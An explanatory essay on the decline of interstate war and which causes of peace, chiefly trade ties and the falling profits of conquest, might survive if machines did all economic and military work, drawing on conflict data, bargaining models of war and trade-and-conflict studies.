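# Which Causes of Peace Between States Would Survive a Fully Automated Economy

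## The decline of interstate war and what automation would change

Interstate war is fighting between the armed forces of two or more states, usually counted as a war once at least 1,000 people have died in battle. Great powers have fought each other far less since 1945 than before, and governments have seldom tried to annex an entire neighboring country. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the Long Peace in a 1986 essay. Scholars have proposed many causes for it: trade, the falling profits of conquest, the wealth that war destroys, fear of casualties, aging populations, public opinion, nuclear weapons, and the norm against conquest, a rule in the UN Charter and in state practice that states may not take territory by force.

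Most of these causes work at least partly through people. Workers produce exports, soldiers die in wars, and citizens form public opinion. A restraint on war is anything that makes a government less willing to start or widen one. If machines did all the work of an economy, including the fighting, some of these restraints might weaken or vanish while others held. How much peace there is to explain is also disputed.

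### What has declined and what has not

The clearest decline is in wars between great powers. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and Soviet pilots flew in the same war, but no two great powers have fought openly on that scale since. The conquest of whole states has nearly stopped too. The largest exception is North Vietnam's absorption of South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Taking part of a country has worked more often. Russia, for example, has held Crimea since 2014.

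Interstate wars of all sizes followed a less regular path. In *Wars are becoming less frequent*, Gleditsch and Pickering (2014) counted the wars under way in each year from the nineteenth century to 2010. The number rose until the second half of the nineteenth century, fell, rose again to a smaller peak around the decolonization of the 1960s, and dropped to a record low after the Cold War, with no interstate wars from 2004 through 2010. The linear trend over the whole period is downward but not statistically significant. In July 2020, the political scientist Dan Reiter wrote that there had been no interstate war since 2003, with the arguable exception of Russia's undeclared war in Ukraine. He could find no equally long gap since before Napoleon (Reiter 2020, *Only the Dead and the Future of War*).

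Counting wars per pair of states makes the decline look steeper. Decolonization and the breakup of the Soviet Union raised the number of sovereign countries from about 50 in 1946 to nearly 200, according to HumanProgress' *The Long Peace*. Fifty states make 1,225 possible pairs and 200 make 19,900, so the same number of wars would give a rate per pair about one-sixteenth as high. This measure is fair if new states bring new chances to fight, but misleading if most of the new pairs, such as Bolivia and Laos, could never have fought each other.

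Civil war has not declined in the same way, and the lull between states was over by February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group, keeps the most widely used count. It lists a conflict once fighting kills at least 25 people in a year, a much lower bar than the 1,000 deaths that make a war. In the program's latest annual release, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the number of interstate conflicts goes from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the series begins in 1946. Bartlett (2026), in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, names all eight:

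- Russia and Ukraine
- Iran and Israel
- India and Pakistan
- Thailand and Cambodia
- Afghanistan and Pakistan
- Israel and Syria
- Israel and Yemen
- the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis

These conflicts differ enormously in size. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted four days. Russia's war in Ukraine caused at least 94,700 battle deaths that year, about 62 percent of the world total.

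The other 57 of the year's 65 conflicts involving a government took place inside states. Thirteen of the 65 passed the threshold for war, the most since 1992. In some civil wars, called internationalized, a foreign government sends troops or other military help to one side, which blurs the line between civil and interstate war. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) had already reported that more governments were backing armed groups in other countries, and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) finds the same growth in the 2025 data.

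UCDP released its last two annual counts in June of the following year, so its full count for 2026 should arrive in mid-2027. Rustad (2026), in PRIO's *Conflict Trends*, writes that the rise has continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran. By her figures, conflicts involving governments caused more battle deaths in the five years through 2025 than in the previous twenty. Nearly all of this happened while people still did most of the work and most of the fighting, so a future rise in war would not by itself show that automation had removed a restraint.

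### The dispute over the trend

Gaddis observed only that the United States and the Soviet Union had not gone to war with each other. In his 2011 book The Better Angels of Our Nature, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued much more broadly that violence of every kind, from homicide to interstate war, has fallen over centuries. Much of his case rests on deaths relative to population, and Reiter observes that he mostly drew line graphs from standard data. Line graphs alone are not enough to distinguish a trend from luck. Long periods without a very large war can occur by chance because war sizes roughly follow a power law, in which most wars are small and a very few are gigantic. The twentieth century's record would look very different without the two world wars.

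*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) describes a test, first published in 2018, of whether the Long Peace could be due to chance. The test uses the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data, the standard list. It keeps the year in which each war began and gives the war a new size, drawn at random from the real sizes. Repeating this many times produces a set of simulated histories in which the underlying danger never changes. Clauset called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter. The real record has 19 large wars from 1823 through 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only 5 from 1940 through 2003, one every 12.8 years. But 62 percent of the simulated histories contain a stretch at least as long and as peaceful, so something like the Long Peace would occur more often than not even if the danger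 never changed. If the danger stays constant, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War is about 43 percent per century.

The heavy tail that makes luck plausible also makes a real change slow to detect. Clauset extended the post-war pattern forward and found that it would become statistically significant about 100 years after 2003. If large wars had stopped completely in 2003, it would have become significant only a few decades sooner. The test therefore reveals little about whether the danger halved in 1945. Clauset concedes that he cannot rule out a change, though he thinks a dramatic one unlikely.

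In his 2019 book Only the Dead, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller separated how often states start fighting from how deadly the fighting becomes. To measure how often, he used militarized disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of force between states, whether or not they become wars. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pinker had objected to an early draft on the grounds that a warship firing missiles at a country that cannot fire back carries little risk of war. Braumoeller found this reasonable and then counted only uses of force that the other side answered. He divided that count by the number of pairs of states able to reach each other, which excludes pairs such as Bolivia and Laos.

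Leaving aside the jumps during the world wars, the median rate of conflict initiation quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half, according to the passages by Bear Braumoeller in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). That drop is the only decline he found. Wars became slightly deadlier, but the change was not statistically significant and chance could easily explain it. He concluded that chance alone may decide which small wars grow into very big ones. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimates that at 50 wars per century, the next hundred years carry a 13 percent chance of a war whose battle deaths exceed one percent of humanity. If so, keeping wars from widening matters as much as preventing them.

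Disputes are an unreliable proxy for wars, however. Gleditsch and Pickering point out that Canada's seizure of four American fishing boats in 1997 counts as a use of force in the data, and that only 313 of 1,553 such cases involved any recorded death. Braumoeller's rule about answered force removes some of these incidents, but he is still measuring friction between states more than war itself.

Studies that use a computer to search the battle-death record for the most likely date of change have results closer to Pinker's view. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modeled the whole range of war sizes instead of only the largest and dated the change to 1950, the year the Korean War began. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found shifts around 1910 and 1950, and further ones around the 1830s and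 1994. The results depend heavily on the unit. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, which compares several of these studies, includes one by Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel that detected a fall after 1950 only in deaths per 100,000 of world population. Clauset distrusts that unit because dividing by world population assumes, in his example, that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. He accepts that the per-person rate has other uses, and it does measure something many people care about, their own chance of dying in a war.

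The standard data have gaps that bias the trend in opposite directions. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, they cover only wars between states that Britain or France recognized, as the Dupuy Institute's *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023) notes, so they omit wars in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. These omissions make the past look too peaceful and would hide a decline. Reiter and his colleagues lowered the threshold to 500 battle deaths and found post-1945 wars missing from the standard data, including fights between China and Taiwan in the 1950s and a war between Tunisia and France in 1961. Leaving out these later wars would exaggerate a decline.

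On this evidence, the lull of the 2000s was real, but its meaning is uncertain, and nobody can show from world totals alone that the danger of a very large war has fallen. The totals are also too small to reveal causes, since most years have two or three wars at most. To learn whether trade or casualties restrain governments, researchers compare thousands of pairs of states over many years or survey voters. Their findings do not depend on whether 1950 was a turning point.

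### What full automation means

A fully automated economy is one in which machines do all production, including military work, more cheaply than people. People may still own property and govern. This definition is stricter than the usual definitions of artificial general intelligence. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, for example, defines that term as AI that can substitute for human labor "across a wide range of the economy", which leaves room for jobs that only people can do well. Under full automation, a government could still choose human soldiers out of pride or trust, but it would pay extra for them.

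No economy in 2026 is close to full automation. AI systems do a growing share of some office work, especially writing software, though people usually set the goals and check the results. Physical work is much less automated, and people still build houses, nurse the sick, repair machines and hold trenches.

### Why costly wars happen at all

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments could in principle avoid the destruction by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division that fighting would produce. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do so. His answer, the bargaining model of war, is now the common starting point for theories of conflict. Goldstein, for example, applies it to a possible war between AI systems and humanity.

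Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each of them. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, the stronger state would get 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and the weaker would get 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both, since the weaker would keep more than 30. The width of this bargaining range, 20, equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If war cost each side only 1, the range would run from 59 to 61.

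The width of the range matters when governments disagree about who would win. If both know these numbers, they can settle on 60 whether the range is wide or narrow. But suppose the stronger state puts its chance of victory at 0.65 and the weaker puts that same chance at 0.55. With costs of 10, the stronger demands at least 55 and the weaker will concede up to 65, so they can still make a deal. With costs of 1, the stronger demands at least 64 and the weaker will concede no more than 56, so the same disagreement leaves no settlement that both would accept.

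The general condition is short. Let p₁ be the stronger state's estimate of its chance of winning, p₂ the weaker state's estimate of that same chance, V the value of the prize, and c₁ and c₂ the costs of war to each. No acceptable deal exists when

(p₁ − p₂) × V > c₁ + c₂

The left side is the size of the disagreement, measured in units of the prize, and the right side is the room for error. Governments cannot easily resolve the disagreement by talking, because each gains by looking stronger or more determined than it is and knows that the other does too.

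In the model, war can result from misjudgment or from a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it grows stronger. This problem can lead a government that fears decline to attack early. A wide range of deals that both sides prefer to war helps here too, up to a point, since a costly war is worth fighting only to prevent a large shift in power.

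The value of the prize matters as much as the costs of war. If the province were worth 10 instead of 100, the disagreement in the example would amount to 1, and combined costs of 2 would be enough to keep the peace. So anyone who argues that automation makes war more likely by lowering its costs also has to say how it changes the value of the things states fight over. Automation could lower the costs while either raising or lowering that value.

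The basic model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, and Goldstein likewise sets aside conflicts of interest within states. An account of the causes of peace has to drop that simplification, because a government is restrained only by the costs its leaders feel. A war that ruins a million families but leaves the ruling circle untouched may count as nearly costless in the inequality above.

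### Four roles that people play

People enter this calculation as workers, soldiers, recruits, occupiers, and citizens. Workers make the goods that countries trade, so a war that disrupts trade is costly, but their output is also part of what a conqueror hopes to seize. Soldiers die, and a government that has to answer for their deaths will weigh them against going to war. Recruits and occupiers are expensive even when there is no fighting, because a person in uniform is not working elsewhere and a hostile province can need large garrisons for years.

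When leaders need votes, taxes or willing conscripts, they have reason to consider the harm a war would do to citizens, because citizens who expect to suffer from it can punish the leaders who plan it. Under full automation as defined here, citizens may still govern, but the government no longer needs their labor. It might or might not still need their consent.

The test for each proposed cause of peace is to find which of these roles it works through and ask how much of the restraint would remain if machines filled that role. Some of it may survive in another form. If war closes the border, an automated factory that sells abroad still loses its customers there and its owners still lose income, although no worker loses a wage. Nuclear deterrence is a useful comparison because it already depends little on human labor. A restraint may also have been weak all along, leaving automation little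 to take away, so the evidence for each cause has to come before any guess about its future.

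## Trade between countries

In 1748 Montesquieu argued that two nations that trade come to depend on each other, and that trade therefore leads naturally to peace. Governments acted on this idea in the 1950s, when France, West Germany and their neighbors began to merge their markets, mainly to prevent another European war. Economists have since built testable models of the idea. These models also help to separate how much of trade's restraint on war comes from workers' wages and skills from how much would remain if machines made everything.

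### How lost trade restrains a government

Two countries trade because each can buy some goods more cheaply than it could make them. War interrupts this trade because governments impose embargoes, ships avoid dangerous waters, and buyers look for other suppliers. Economists count this loss, along with lost lives and output, in the opportunity cost of war, which is everything a state gives up by fighting. More trade should therefore widen the bargaining range.

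Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, modelled how this affects negotiations between two leaders in a dispute. Each leader knows better than the other how badly a war would hurt their own country. As in the basic bargaining model, each gains by bluffing, here by claiming to fear war less than they do. The more a war would hurt the two countries combined, the more likely the leaders are to reach a deal despite the bluffing.

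Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, gives the result as a formula. Let c₁ and c₂ be the opportunity costs of war for the two countries, as percentages of their consumption, and let η measure how uncertain the leaders are about each other's costs. Once a dispute has begun, the chance of a peaceful settlement is

((c₁ + c₂) / η)²

as long as c₁ + c₂ is smaller than η, and 100 percent otherwise. The formula squares the ratio because each side has a hidden cost. If the two countries' losses add up to 80 percent of η, the chance of a settlement is 64 percent. If trade lifts them to 90 percent of η, the chance rises to 81 percent.

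To avoid a war, the country that would lose more from it concedes, on average, half the difference between the two countries' losses. Thoenig estimates that a high-intensity war in 2018 would have cost Ukraine 8.9 percent of its consumption and Russia 6.9 percent, so Ukraine would have had to give up about 1 percent of its consumption to avoid one. Trade with a rival thus makes a country safer but weakens its bargaining position.

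### Why trade with everyone else can have the opposite effect

A country at war loses most of its imports from the enemy but can usually keep buying from neutrals. If bombing has made its own goods scarce, these imports help make up for the shortage. Wide trade with the rest of the world therefore reduces the economic harm of fighting any one country, and with it the pressure to settle.

Thoenig assumes that war cuts productivity by 8 percent on both sides, raises the cost of trading with the enemy by 46 percent and raises the cost of trading with neutrals by 2.6 percent. Under these assumptions, each percentage point of a country's spending that goes to the rival's goods adds about 0.46 points to its opportunity cost of war. Each point that goes to neutral goods subtracts about 0.054 points, because those goods avoid the 8 percent productivity loss but cost 2.6 percent more to trade.

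In 2018, India's and Pakistan's shares of spending on each other's goods added up to 0.8 percent, and their shares of spending on goods from all other countries added up to 45.2 percent. The pair would lose 16 points from destruction and 0.4 from lost trade with each other, but imports from neutral countries would reduce the loss by 2.4, leaving 13.9. Thoenig sets η at 16.3, so the chance that a dispute ends peacefully is (13.9 / 16.3)², or about 73 percent. For China and the United States, the mutual share is 8.6 percent and the outside share is 37.8 percent. Their combined loss is 17.9, which is above η, so the formula gives a 100 percent chance that a dispute ends peacefully.

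These figures are not forecasts, because Thoenig chose η to fit the spread of his own cost estimates and assumed that leaders have no preference between peace and war apart from the economics. The ranking of country pairs is more informative than the percentages. It also implies, as Martin and his co-authors concluded in 2008, that a general opening of world trade should make a world war less likely and a war between two neighbors more likely.

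### What war has done to trade

Trade can deter war only if war interrupts trade. *Collateral Damage* (Glick and Taylor, 2005) tested this with trade data from 1870 to 1997, comparing each pair of countries in war years with the same pair in peacetime and allowing for changes in income and other influences. Trade between enemies fell by 85 percent and trade between belligerents and neutrals by 12 percent. Both took about ten years to recover. Martin and colleagues found a smaller drop of about 38 percent between enemies and none with neutrals. Their data begin in 1950, after the world wars, and include disputes in which states only displayed force.

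*The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* (Grinberg 2026) points out that states often go on trading with the enemy while they fight. Ukraine sent 25.7 percent of its exports to Russia in 2012 and still sent 9.9 percent there in 2016, two years after the fighting began, according to figures by Korovkin and Makarin that Thoenig cites. Russia was still Ukraine's largest trading partner. Trade that leaders expect to continue through a war does not restrain them from starting one.

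The losses can still be large. The Second World War cost the countries that fought it, on average, the equivalent of 6.6 percent of GDP every year in perpetuity, and lost trade made up 2.5 points of that. Glick and Taylor estimated that the First World War cost twice as much in lost trade as in the lost earnings of the people it killed. But almost every important trading nation took part in these wars. A war between two countries would interrupt much less trade if the rest of the world stayed open.

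### Whether trade reduces conflict

It is hard to tell from world totals whether trade reduces conflict. Trade and disputes both increased in the decades before 1914 and both fell between the world wars. After 1945 trade grew while disputes became rarer, and after 1990 trade grew much faster without any clear further fall in disputes. Comparing pairs of countries can also mislead, because neighbors both trade more and quarrel more, and hostile governments restrict trade. Some early studies found that pairs with more trade fought less, while Katherine Barbieri's work in the 1990s found that they fought more. Barbieri did not allow for distance, which strongly affects both trade and war.

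Martin and his co-authors dealt with the problem by following the same pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000 and using variation in trade that conflict should not influence. Trade between two countries lowered their chance of a militarized dispute, while openness to other countries raised it, as the model predicts. They estimate that thirty years of globalization raised the chance of a dispute by around 20 percent on balance for countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart, and changed it very little for distant pairs.

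The best recent evidence on whether trade between two countries promotes peace comes from air freight. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, used data from 1962 to 2014, when flying goods became much cheaper relative to shipping them. Philip Luck and Christopher Meissner, one of the study's authors, explain the design in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels 14,000 kilometers and an airplane less than 3,000, so cheaper flights made trade between the two countries much easier. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. Nobody chose this geography for political reasons, so the extra trade should not merely reflect friendlier relations.

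Doubling trade between two countries in this way reduced their chance of militarized conflict by roughly 30 percent. Evidence from the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, supports the same conclusion. The largest reductions were in East and Southeast Asia, including China, South Korea and the Philippines. The absolute effect is small, though. By Thoenig's count, countries within 1,000 kilometers of each other had about a 1.9 percent chance of a militarized dispute in an average year over the two centuries to 2014, and a 30 percent cut would bring that to about 1.3 percent.

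Airplanes also carried tourists, students and diplomats, so part of the effect may come from people meeting each other, although Feng and colleagues report that the result holds up against a wide range of alternative explanations. The estimate covers only trade between two countries, so it does not contradict the finding that trade with third countries has the opposite effect, and it cannot show what happens when all trade grows at once.

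Trade agreements may reduce the risk of war independently of the volume of trade. Vincent Vicard, an economist whose work Thoenig reviews, studied disputes from 1950 to 1991 and found no significant effect of bilateral trade on whether they escalated to war. But he found that customs unions and common markets cut the chance of escalation by about two-thirds, even after he allowed for the volume of trade. Such agreements bring heads of government and officials together regularly, which may help each side judge what the other wants. Automating factories would not end those meetings, as long as people still govern and the agreements still have something to regulate.

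### Decoupling from a rival

If trade with a rival keeps the peace, cutting it should reduce security. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) estimates this effect for the United States and China, using a richer model that includes trade in parts and materials. It estimates that the American opportunity cost of a war with China peaked in 2014 at 14.4 percent of consumption. Most of that comes from an assumed 13 percent fall in output, and the two countries' trade ties account for only about 1.3 points.

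In the model, they then raised the cost of Chinese goods entering the United States by 25 percent. China's exports to the United States fell to about a third of their previous level, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully fell from 100 percent to about 97 percent. A tariff can still benefit a large buyer, since it can push foreign sellers' prices down. The most profitable increase in trade costs was 13 percent when they ignored the risk of war and 8 percent when they included it.

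The 97 percent depends on where the calculation starts. Mayer and colleagues set η so that the two countries' costs of war in 2018 were just enough to guarantee a settlement. If those costs had been more than enough, a modest tariff would not have raised the risk. If the relationship was already dangerous, with a chance of settlement of 70 percent or less, cutting trade could even be worthwhile, because it would make a likely war less damaging. The same formula gives a rough estimate for losing all trade ties. If that lowered each side's cost of war from 14.4 to 13.1 percent of consumption, the chance of settlement would fall from 100 to about 83 percent. By this reckoning, lost trade is a small part of what a war would cost the two countries, but removing it would matter if those costs were barely enough to keep the peace.

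Ukraine halved its imports from Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) estimates that this reduced Ukraine's losses in a war by nearly 2 percentage points of consumption and raised the probability of war by more than 5 percentage points. It also finds that a credible Western threat in 2021 to impose the sanctions in force by 2024 could have deterred the invasion. This complicates the rule about neutral trade, because wide trade with the rest of the world restrains a country from war, instead of cushioning its losses, if the rest of the world will cut that trade off. The result assumes that Russia's leaders cared about their citizens' consumption, which is hard to verify for an autocracy.

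The opposite view is that dependence invites aggression. Europe's purchases of Russian energy did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine, and ESSEC Knowledge's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest*, which presents research by Damien Besancenot and Radu Vranceanu, describes them as a weakness that Vladimir Putin hoped to exploit. On this argument, a government that accepts the pain of decoupling proves that it is ready to resist. In Thoenig's formula, this signal would lower the uncertainty, η, and so could make peace more likely, although the lost trade would make it less likely. Which effect is larger probably varies from case to case. However, the gas trade linked Russia to the European Union, which Russia did not invade, so the invasion of Ukraine is weak evidence against the claim that trade between two countries keeps them from fighting each other.

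### The objection from 1914

Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though Britain was Germany's largest export market. The English writer Norman Angell had argued before the war that economic ties made a war between great powers too costly to be worthwhile. If trade were a strong restraint, it should have prevented this war.

The political scientist Dale Copeland, in a 1996 article and a 2015 book, replied that leaders act on the trade they expect rather than on its current volume. A country that depends heavily on imports has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects them to continue, but it may attack while it still can if it expects to be cut off. Copeland argues that German leaders before 1914 feared losing access to markets and raw materials that the British, French and Russian empires controlled. Japan in 1941 is a clearer case. It bought most of its oil from the United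 States, which stopped the sales that summer, and Japan attacked in December.

This is a commitment problem, as described in the previous section, because suppliers cannot easily promise to keep selling. The models above leave it out, since in them war comes only from misjudged costs. The weakness of Copeland's reply is that expectations are hard to observe, and a historian who knows that a war followed can usually find some pessimism in the archives. In 1914, German generals feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong to beat, which explains the timing at least as well as fears about trade do. The documents and dates fit Copeland's account much better in Japan's case.

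### What an automated economy would still trade

Full automation would remove differences in wages and skills as a reason to trade. A garment factory in Bangladesh would have no advantage over one in Belgium if the same machines did the sewing in both. The share of trade that rests on cheap labor depends on how it is defined. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2019 that only about 18 percent of trade in goods went from a country to one at least five times as rich per person. Other trade rests on skills, such as engineering, which would also lose their export value once any buyer could run an equally capable machine.

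Other reasons to trade have nothing to do with workers.

| What the trade rests on | Examples | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Low wages | clothing, phone assembly, call centers | Little reason left to trade |
| Scarce skills | engineering, consulting, precision tools | Shrinks as capable machines spread |
| Minerals and energy | copper, lithium, oil | Remains, though solar power replaces some fuel |
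| Land and climate | soybeans, coffee, timber | Remains unless indoor farming becomes very cheap |
| Scale and know-how | advanced chips, airliners | Remains while a few plants can supply the world |
| Patents and designs | medicines, software, AI models | Remains while governments enforce the owners' rights |

Countries with identical machines can still gain from trade, even when there are no wages, if their natural resources differ. Suppose one robot-hour produces either 10 kilograms of copper or one battery in Chile, and either 2 kilograms of copper or one battery in Japan, where the ore is poor. Japan needs five robot-hours to produce 10 kilograms of copper itself. If it can trade one battery for 5 kilograms, it needs only two robot-hours, which it uses to make two batteries. Chile also gains, because it gives up 5 kilograms of copper to get a battery by trading and 10 to make one itself.

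Trade in this section's models does not depend on wage differences either, because each country makes its own varieties of goods and buyers want some of each. The only input is labor, but Mayer and his co-authors interpret it as "equipped labor", workers together with their machines, and the arithmetic would be the same for machines alone. A fall in exports, which lowers wages in their model, would then lower the machine owners' income instead.

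### Whether robots would make countries self-sufficient

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) take the opposite view in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, a set of possible scenarios in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone. In the scenario about states, robots take over mining, manufacturing and farming, and cheap solar power replaces imported fuel, so countries stop needing one another. Diplomacy through trade becomes less effective, each government prepares for war, and the preparations raise tension further. Critch and Tsimerman add that some governments will choose self-sufficiency even where trade would be cheaper.

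Cheaper machines alone would not produce this result. If robot-hours became ten times as abundant in both Chile and Japan, copper would still be five times harder to get in Japan, and the two would still gain by trading, in the same proportion. Trade shrinks when countries become more alike in what they can make, or when shipping becomes expensive relative to production. Automation would make countries more alike in manufacturing, but it would also make ships, ports and customs offices cheaper to run. The World Trade Organization's World Trade Report 2025 projects that AI could increase world trade in goods and services by nearly 40 percent by 2040, partly by lowering such costs. That projection assumes people still work, so it is weak evidence about full automation, but it suggests that AI may increase trade at first.

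The need for chips and rare earths also makes early self-sufficiency less likely. China has a near monopoly on mining and refining rare earths and on making magnets from them, a case Isabelle Méjean discusses in the VoxTalks Economics podcast episode *The Safety Paradox*. Gaillard, Santacreu and colleagues (2025) find in *Economists Wake Up to West's Trade and Technology Dependence on China* that China dominates the markets for critical inputs more generally. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes the great majority of the most advanced chips, and one in the Netherlands, ASML, is the only seller of the machines that print their finest patterns. An economy run by robots would need more of all these things than today's, since robots contain magnets and run on chips.

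The importance of these goods for war depends on how hard they are to replace, and their share of trade can be misleading. Thoenig uses a standard formula for what a country loses if all its imports stop. A country that spends 80 percent of its income on its own goods loses about 4 percent of its consumption if buyers can readily switch to domestic substitutes, which he assumes for trade as a whole. If switching is much harder, with a trade elasticity of 1 instead of his 5, the same country loses 20 percent. Automation could therefore eliminate most trade by volume, by letting each country make its own shirts and furniture, while removing much less of the cost of a war. It could also remove much of that cost while leaving most trade in place, if it provided substitutes for the few inputs that now have none. Thoenig left rare earths and advanced chips out of his model and notes that this probably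 makes his estimates of the losses too low.

Thoenig also simulated two rivals stopping all trade with the whole world. The average chance of a peaceful settlement rose from about 53 percent to 96 percent for neighboring countries, but fell from 100 percent to 96 percent for China and the United States and for France and Germany. The chance is the same for all pairs because only the destruction of war still deters them. It rises for neighbors because they no longer have neutral suppliers to soften the damage.

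That result applies poorly to a fully automated economy. The simulation keeps trade barriers in place during the war, so a bombed country cannot buy abroad. A country that had merely stopped needing imports could start buying them again once its factories were in ruins. Imports would still reduce the harm it suffered in a war, but the prospect of losing them would no longer discourage it from fighting. On this point, Critch and Tsimerman's worry is better founded than the simulation suggests.

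Some of the remaining trade would restrain governments more than the rest. A country that uses an enemy's patented medicines can ignore the patents, as the United States did when it seized German chemical patents during the First World War. But if a country depends on an AI model that runs on the enemy's computers, the enemy can switch it off. China and the United States both depend on Taiwan for advanced chips. In the models, neutral suppliers soften the loss of trade with an enemy, but a war over Taiwan would probably stop its chip exports to everyone, which would make the war far more damaging for both sides.

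Trade in a few essential goods is also the most likely to cause the trouble that Copeland describes. A government can use a single mineral as a weapon more easily than it can use the ordinary trade of a hundred thousand firms. China has tightened export licensing for rare earths since 2023, and CSIS lists this alongside Russian gas as a case where dependence created a vulnerability. If automation ended ordinary trade and left only trade in such goods, each side would have more reason to fear being cut off and less reason to value the relationship. The temptation to seize a mine instead of buying from it is part of the question of whether conquest is profitable.

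For trade to discourage war, someone with influence must also feel its loss. In May 2026, the chief executives of Tesla, Apple, Boeing and Nvidia accompanied Donald Trump to Beijing (Wei 2026, *The World Economy After the Trump-Xi Summit*). Their businesses depend on good relations with China. Under full automation, the people with a stake in trade would mostly be owners like these. They would be fewer than the workers and exporters who have a stake now, and the owners of arms factories could lobby against them. A government that owned the machines itself would lose revenue directly if trade stopped.

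Whether this restraint survives therefore depends mainly on how long each country could do without what its rival sells, and on whether its leaders expect to be able to keep buying it. A government with a two-year stock of magnets, and with machines that can build a refinery in eighteen months, would lose little by fighting its supplier, however much it imported in peacetime. If it had only three months of stock and could not have a refinery for ten years, it would lose a great deal, even if magnets made up a tiny part of its import bill.

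## The profits of conquest

A government that depends on a foreign mine can keep paying for the ore, find a substitute, or send an army to take the mine. Since 1945, governments have rarely sent the army. One explanation is that conquest is no longer profitable, because it brings in less, costs more, or both. If so, this restraint depends on what wealth consists of and who does the fighting and occupying, both of which full automation would change.

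### Wealth that an army cannot carry home

For most of history, wealth came mainly from farmland, and whoever held the land collected its income. The political scientist Richard Rosecrance argued that this changed once rich economies came to depend on skilled people. Unlike land, skilled people can leave and take their knowledge with them, and money can leave even faster. When Iraqi occupiers searched bank computers in Kuwait City in August 1990, they found that the deposits had already been transferred abroad electronically.

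Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, thought that people's ability to flee did little by itself to protect a country, since a fast and ruthless invader can close the borders before most of them get out. He looked for reasons why conquest would yield less than the conqueror hoped even if everyone stayed and nobody resisted. Conquerors once shipped home grain and machinery, but modern machines lose much of their value without the workers who know how to run and repair them. New products need investors willing to take risks, and investors do not trust an occupying army to let them keep their profits. Occupiers also have to supervise their workers. An overseer can see whether a laborer is digging but has trouble telling a lazy engineer from one who is thinking through a hard problem, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation.

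Companies have also spread their production across borders. A conqueror who seizes a factory that makes car transmissions may find that the engines, body panels and suspensions come from three other countries. The car company will probably look for another supplier, because a counterattack could destroy the captured factory and sanctions could block its exports. Companies share research across borders too. In 1992, IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed to develop a new computer chip together, so a country that invaded one of their home countries would have captured only part of the technology. As foreign investment became easier, a country that wanted a factory abroad could let its companies buy one.

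Brooks claimed that these arguments together showed that conquest had become much less profitable, but only among the most advanced economies. He did not think any one argument was decisive alone. The arguments are also deductions that nobody has been able to test, because nobody has conquered such an economy since the Second World War.

### Occupations that paid

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) had already reached a different conclusion by studying five occupations of industrial societies: the German occupation of Belgium in the First World War, the French-led occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, Nazi-occupied Western Europe, and Soviet-controlled Eastern Europe. He asked only whether an occupied country yields more than it costs to hold, leaving out the cost of conquest and any sanctions by other states.

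He found that ruthless occupiers could profit. Most people in an industrial society don't grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between work and hunger. Video cameras, microphones and computerized records help the police more than they help a resistance movement. He attributed the two failures in Belgium and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation to a lack of ruthlessness. He considered it conservative to count a conquered country as worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

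France under German occupation is a striking example of how much a conqueror can extract. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes French payments to Germany from 1940 to 1944 as one of the largest international transfers on record. They calculate that the payments required France to cut consumption by 16 percent for twenty years. The French government raised the money through taxes, borrowing and money creation, which spared Germany much of the work of collecting it.

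Brooks objected that these cases may be unusually favorable. A country whose people and army fight hard would be difficult to exploit, but it is also difficult to conquer, so it seldom appears in a sample of occupations. Britain might have been a much less profitable possession in 1940 than France. He also disputed the Soviet case, the only one after 1945. A RAND Corporation study estimated that the Soviet empire cost up to 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of that going to Eastern Europe. A 1988 report to the Soviet premier estimated the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year.

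Liberman presents convincing evidence that a conqueror in the 1940s could extract a great deal from a modern country for several years. That evidence is of little use for judging decades of occupation or an economy built on research.

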